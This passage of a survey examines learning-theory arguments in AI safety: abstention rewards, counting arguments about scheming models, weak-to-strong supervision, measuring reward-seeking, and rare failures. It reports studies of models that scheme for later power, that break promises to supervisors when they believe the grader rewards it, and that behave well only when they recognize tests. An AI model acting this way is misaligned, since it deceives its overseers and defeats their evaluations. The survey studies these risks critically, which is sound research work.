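Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report one such comparison from an early phase of their work. They trained some models with a reward for correct answers only and others with a reward that also penalized errors. They then tested all the models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t points and abstaining earned 0, where t was the stated confidence threshold, either 60% or 80%. This is the rule above on a different scale. The table gives average points per 100 questions.

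| Model | Training reward | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Correct answers only | −37.1 | −49.8 |
| | With penalty | −3.4 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct answers only | −13.6 | −18.6 |
| | With penalty | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answers only | −13.3 | −34.7 |
| | With penalty | +3.4 | −3.7 |

In all six cases, the reward made a large difference in the direction the guessing result predicts. This supports one part of the causal claim, that a reward treating errors like abstentions leads a model to make more harmful errors. It does not show that benchmark scores affect developers' choices in the same way. In five of the six cases, the model trained with a penalty still did slightly worse than one that always abstained.

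In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an answer with probability p of being right earned 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earned r, a model should answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2.

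| Reward for abstaining | Answer only above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A reward of −0.5 for abstaining therefore gives a model no reason to do so, and neither model abstained at that level. Abstention increased as the reward rose, as the formula implies. Qwen's abstentions replaced far more wrong answers than right ones, so they were fairly well chosen.

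Granite's were not. When abstaining earned nothing, it got about 71% of the questions it answered right, an average of 0.43 points per answer. It should have kept giving many of those answers when abstaining earned 0.3, but it declined every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite clearly had not learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones if it declined them all.

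On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and never did after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces occasionally, so Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples of abstention. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, wrong answers then fell to 26%, compared with 54% for the original model when it had the option to abstain, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

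Terven and colleagues explain why changing the penalty may have no effect in such cases. Their training method samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Their scoring rule deducts t points for every answer and adds 1 point if it is right. If all the sampled responses are answers, the deduction is the same for each and cancels out, so the model receives the same training signal whether the threshold is 60% or 90%.

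### Knowing which answers to withhold

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared four versions of reinforcement learning against a separate selector that decides whether to show an answer. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers by Qwen3-14B, each marked right or wrong. They also tested a filter that needed less compute, based on the original model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be true and adjusted on 500 further questions. They used thresholds of 65% and 85%.

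| Method | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: answers that were wrong | TriviaQA: points per 100 | NQ-Open: points per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Filter using the model's own estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |
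| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Telling the model the threshold was not enough, as in Kalai and colleagues' case study. Training made it much more cautious, but the differences between the four versions of reinforcement learning varied from run to run, so they were inconclusive. The selector gave the clearest improvement over the filter. It showed more answers, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It had learned from labeled errors, the kind of information that makes detection possible in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem.

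On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector and the filter had been trained and tuned on TriviaQA, and their estimates did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open. Part of the deficit came from strict automatic grading. A review of 150 responses from both sets found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed cases raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.4, still below zero.

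The guessing result gives the right threshold when a model has an accurate estimate of p, the probability that its answer is correct. If it estimates p at 80% when it is really 40%, a penalty of 3 will not stop it from answering. Better scoring removes a reason to guess, but a model can respond correctly to that change only if its confidence is reliable for the questions people ask.

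## Safety arguments that rely on learning theory

Tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, so arguments about AI safety often rely on claims about what training tends to produce. Some of these claims come from learning theory. Each argument has several premises, and experiments support only some of them.

### Counting the models that fit the data

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training on varied, long tasks would produce a schemer if the resulting model were goal-directed, somewhat better than humans and aware of its own situation.

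One argument for expecting models to scheme relies on counting. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training data, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something about training prevents it.

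Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict overfitting. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to other problems, yet the network generalized.

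Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image networks to do this, and found some that were nearly perfect on the training set but got less than 53% right on the test set, where guessing gets 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "schemer" and "non-schemer", for instance, gives a 50% chance of scheming. The classical capacity bounds were vacuous for a related reason, since they had to allow for every function a network could represent.

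The comparison with overfitting shows that counting functions is a poor way to predict what training will find, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Overfitting raises the error on held-out data, so developers can see that networks avoid it. A schemer would also do well on held-out data, so the same test wouldn't reveal it. Networks generalize partly because researchers spent decades finding designs and training methods that make this happen, and they have much less experience preventing scheming.

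Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has goals that can be counted separately from its behavior. The counting argument is more plausible if a model contains a "goal slot", so that the same planning ability could serve any goal put into it. They expect training to produce a collection of habits instead, because a fully general planner must keep information that is useless for its current task. They see a goal as a summary of how a model behaves, and they think counting possible goals does not help predict what training will produce.

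### Counting programs and parameters

Defenders of counting reply that we should count programs and give simpler ones more weight, for example by giving a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k). Storing arbitrary answers to the 992 addition problems takes about 14,200 bits, so all the programs that store them have a combined weight of roughly 2^(−14,200). A program that adds might take only a few hundred bits, and would far outweigh all of them combined. The weighted count therefore predicts generalization, for the same reason that compression bounds can be non-vacuous.

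For scheming, the weighted count could favor either schemers or the sincere model, which has the intended goal. Suppose it takes g bits to specify that goal. A schemer doesn't need it, but needs r extra bits to work out that good behavior in training will serve its own purposes. If g is 60, r is 40 and goals that would motivate scheming make up a quarter of the total weight of possible goals, schemers outweigh the sincere model by about 260,000 to one. If r is 80 instead, the sincere model outweighs schemers by about four million to one.

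Nobody has measured either number. A model that already understands what its developers want might need only a short pointer to that knowledge, which would make g small. Belrose and Pope add that "simple" has no fixed meaning here. If a simple hypothesis is one with a short description, and the description language gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely.

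They also argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. This counts somewhat against scheming, but language models also learn to respond sharply to small changes, such as the addition of "not" to an instruction.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a volume of parameter settings instead of counting programs. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more settings work almost equally well. For example, with one parameter w, a loss of w² has a λ of 1/2 and a loss of w⁴ has a λ of 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the volume is ten times larger for w⁴ than for w².

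For n training examples, the theory gives a solution with average loss L a weight of about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Suppose one solution has a λ of 100, and another has a λ of 150 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per example. With 100,000 examples, the second solution's lower loss raises its relative log weight by 100 nats, but its larger λ lowers it by 576, so the simpler solution has the greater weight. With a million examples, these figures become 1,000 and 691, and the more accurate solution has the greater weight. The theory thus predicts that a learner can switch from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows.

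Timaeus, a research organization, applies this theory to AI safety. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly while training small transformers. They used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages, then matched the stages to changes inside the models, such as the formation of induction heads. This is evidence that λ tracks real changes in what a network learns, but the researchers identified the stages only after the training runs were complete.

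The theorem also describes a Bayesian learner, which in effect samples parameters in proportion to how well they fit, but developers train networks by gradient descent. In the experiment that Wilson cites, networks found by random draws generalized about as well as trained ones, which suggests that the difference may not matter much for small networks. To apply the theory to scheming, someone would still have to compare λ for a schemer and a sincere model with the same loss, and nobody knows how to do that before such models exist.

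There is good evidence that training favors simple solutions. The counting argument for scheming also assumes that schemers are simpler or more numerous under the measure that training follows, and no tested theory supports or refutes that assumption. As stated, the argument can't be tested as a prediction about real models.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues simulated this situation by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. Measured against the true labels, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization, though it did worse than when it was trained on true labels. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-2 was larger when the two models disagreed more.

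Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained this pattern with a theorem about predicting numbers. The weak model is the teacher and the strong one is the student. Misfit is the average squared difference between their predictions after the student has trained on the teacher's labels. The theorem states that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

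If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof treats each model's predictions as a point, with the average squared difference as the squared distance. The student ends up at the point closest to the teacher within the set of functions the student can learn. Suppose this set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its functions. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

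In experiments on synthetic and real data, the improvement matched the misfit almost exactly. Charikar and colleagues' standard case trains only the last, linear layer of the strong model. The set of functions the model can learn is then flat, so the angle is a right angle and the improvement must equal the misfit if the set contains the true function. The close match therefore mainly confirms that the strong models could represent the tasks well, which was not guaranteed.

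A safety case would need more than this. Developers can measure the misfit without knowing the right answers, but they would have to subtract it from the teacher's error, which they can't measure if human supervisors don't know how often they are wrong. Disagreement alone isn't evidence of improvement either, since a student too limited to learn from a perfect teacher would also disagree with that teacher.

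The theorem also does not guarantee any improvement if the student can represent the teacher's mistakes exactly, because the misfit is then zero. A more capable model might be better at predicting what its supervisors will wrongly approve. Success in overcoming GPT-2's mistakes is therefore weak evidence about a system that understands its supervisors' mistakes well.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with log loss. It also relaxed the convexity requirement by considering mixtures of k strong models, which introduces an error term that shrinks as k grows. The theorem is therefore relevant to more kinds of training, but the strong models must still be able to represent the task.

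In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) took a different approach, based on how the student labels similar inputs. Suppose a teacher mislabels a film review but correctly labels many paraphrases of it. A student that usually gives paraphrases the same label can't copy the mistake without also getting many of the paraphrases wrong. The theorem assumes that the inputs the teacher mislabels are similar to enough inputs it labels correctly, and that the student gives most similar inputs the same label.

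Lang and colleagues tested this with a teacher that labeled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The teacher gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier that used the representations of a pretrained language model. The table gives the largest error across five training runs.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Calculated limit on student's error | Student's measured error |
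|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labeled by the teacher | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labeled by the teacher | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, without a label | – | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, without a label | – | 33% | 29% |

All four limits held. They also correctly guaranteed an improvement over the teacher for negative reviews but not for positive ones. However, Lang and colleagues couldn't calculate exactly how well the neighbors were connected, because that would require searching an enormous number of sets. They used a random search instead, which may have missed the worst case and made the limits too low. Their calculation also used the true labels, which supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

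*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what a student gains from its own pretraining, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines what happens when misleading patterns in the data affect the teacher. Such patterns matter for safety because human mistakes are often systematic, and a strong model can learn a systematic mistake more easily than a random one.

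Both 2024 theorems agree with the general finding of 2023, but they came after it, so this agreement does not count as a successful prediction. The theorems' quantitative predictions did hold, but in a narrower setting, where researchers knew the right answers and trained simple classifiers on fixed representations.

### What reinforcement learning selects

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely, along with any traits those responses happen to share. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for responses that have a trait and 0 for the others, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. The change in the trait's frequency is then the covariance of ω and s.

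For example, suppose 20% of responses flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering response by 1.2 and of every other response by 0.95. The share of flattering responses rises to 24%. This increase of 0.04 equals the covariance between whether a response flatters and the factor by which its probability is multiplied. The equation holds regardless of the reward or how the update was produced.

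Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. In runs where at least half the hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the change in the model's behavior.

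The researchers calculated ω from the updated model, so the match isn't a successful forecast. Any disagreement would have come from sampling error or a mistake in the calculation. Forecasting the change would require calculating ω from the reward before the update. That is possible if a model stores a separate probability for every response, but in a neural network, reinforcing one response also changes the probabilities of others. A forecast therefore needs a theory of how training on some responses affects the rest.

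*Physics of RL*, a post online by March 2026, proposes a toy model of this kind for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking AI model tries to work out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The toy model sorts attempts at a task into those that use reward-seeking and those that use task-specific skills. In the toy model, both kinds improve with practice, and some of the improvement transfers to other tasks. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts with an advantage or improves fast enough.

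The post's main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If developers spread a fixed budget over 1,000 training tasks instead of 10, a trick that works on only one task gets a hundredth of the practice, while guessing what graders want can get as much practice as before. In the simulations, a model initially less inclined to seek reward still ended up doing so if there were enough tasks.

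The hypothesis requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as competing skills. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve performance when the model does think about reward. The post calls this assumption probably unrealistic. The general argument applies to any widely useful skill, including understanding what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could select, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how traits that are already common before reinforcement learning can gain the most from it.

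In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes the training pressures that make traits more common, and they report verifying it on different models and training pipelines. They too predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

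The best measurements of reward-seeking came between the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one programming style and the users or developers preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences.

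If one copy of the model believes the grader likes a style and uses it 70% of the time, and the other believes the grader dislikes it and uses it 40% of the time, the "grader gap" is 30 percentage points. Because the grader and the other party always disagree, a model that followed only its users' preferences would have a negative gap. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero.

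Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports figures for a test in which a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

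The method also detected differences the researchers knew about. The average gap was 33 points for an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to exploit flaws in its grading.

These results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't test the prediction about variety. Later versions of o3 had received more training, and nobody compared equal amounts of training that differed in variety. *Physics of RL* was written with knowledge of models that reasoned about reward, so the existence of reward-seeking wasn't a new prediction. The claim about variety was made before any direct test of it, and no such test has been done yet.

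*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to published versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and found no increase in reward-seeking. The training of Olmo 3 and o3 differed in many ways, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking by a measurable amount. A theory should be able to explain why. Developers could test the prediction about task variety by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, using the same amount of computing for each, then comparing their grader gaps.

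### Rare failures

Reizinger and colleagues' construction showed that a model with low average loss can still fail on very rare prompts. If a model behaves disastrously on one prompt in a million, and each such failure adds 10 nats to the loss, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. The bounds on log loss described earlier are all far too loose to rule out such failures.

Testing for failures directly gives a better bound, but it takes many trials. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Establishing a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A service that met this limit and handled a billion requests a day could still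 fail 1,000 times a day.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the trials to train or choose the model. If developers did use them, they can apply the counting argument behind the compression bounds. For a model picked from 2^k candidates, the limit rises to (k ln 2 + 3)/n. Even if post-training changed the model by only 100 bits (k = 100), lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 72 million trials without a failure.

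The trials must also be independent. If a tester produces 1,000 slight variations of each of 3,000 prompts, and the model always responds the same way to all variations of a prompt, the three million trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the trials come from the conditions in which the model will be used. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input dangerous if it gives a model a real opportunity to go rogue successfully. Developers can't safely run millions of trials on such inputs. If one input in 10 million is dangerous, three million ordinary trials have only a 26% chance of including one, so a model that would go rogue at every opportunity would usually pass.

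Artificial opportunities to misbehave can replace real ones only if the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research reported that models' growing ability to recognize alignment tests complicated the results of an earlier study with OpenAI. Running more trials doesn't help if a model behaves well because it recognizes them as tests.

Developers therefore have to rely on good behavior carrying over from training to new situations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on examples that resembled the test also improved test scores, but not results in separate audits.

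Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less optimistic, saying that attempts to shape Claude's character often affected its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings could be right, since they concern different training methods. No theorem described so far would have predicted which methods' effects would generalize. Theories of length generalization come closest because they predict which rules a network will extend to longer inputs, but they cover only simple tasks with exact answers.

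### How far to invest in theory

Researchers disagree about whether better theory could solve these problems. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for both theory and experiments, including proofs that, under stated conditions, an agent can't exploit its reward, hide its abilities during training or behave differently after deployment. The conditions matter because an unconditional guarantee would have to cover situations that nobody can describe in advance.

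Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents in which one could state and prove that a system is aligned with its user. The usual guarantees for such agents assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. No agent can completely model a world that contains it, so Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

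That work drops a premise that would certainly be false, which is better than proving more theorems from it. But its theorems concern idealized agents, and developers don't build language models to match them, so an experiment on a current model would not test the theory. The theory's value for safety depends on whether developers eventually build systems that meet its premises.

Timaeus's approach is closer to current practice because researchers can estimate the learning coefficient in trained networks. Like the proposed learning mechanics, it could be useful without a complete theory of goals. The case for it would be stronger if researchers used it to predict, before a training run, when a particular unwanted behavior will appear.

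Others would put direct measurement first. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for predicting human extinction from AI without offering a theory that data could refute. The counting argument for scheming has the same flaw, but data could refute the prediction about varied training.

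But using tests to rule out very rare failures, or to predict what a model would do with a real opportunity to go rogue, also requires an assumption about how behavior generalizes. With a theory, researchers can at least state that assumption precisely enough to check it in less dangerous cases.

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, so proofs may soon be the easiest part of this work. Researchers could use them to replace unknown constants with numbers, or to find out which premises a guarantee needs. Easier proofs will not close every gap. For example, Yang and colleagues showed that no computable formula can give the training length that guarantees generalization on C-RASP tasks.

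When AI can prove theorems quickly, it also becomes easier to start with a desired conclusion and search for assumptions that imply it. A proof checker can confirm that Charikar and colleagues' inequality follows from its premises, but not that a strong model can represent what its supervisors really want, or that test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Only evidence about the model and its users can settle these questions, so AI that proves theorems will help safety most where it derives predictions that researchers have the resources to test.
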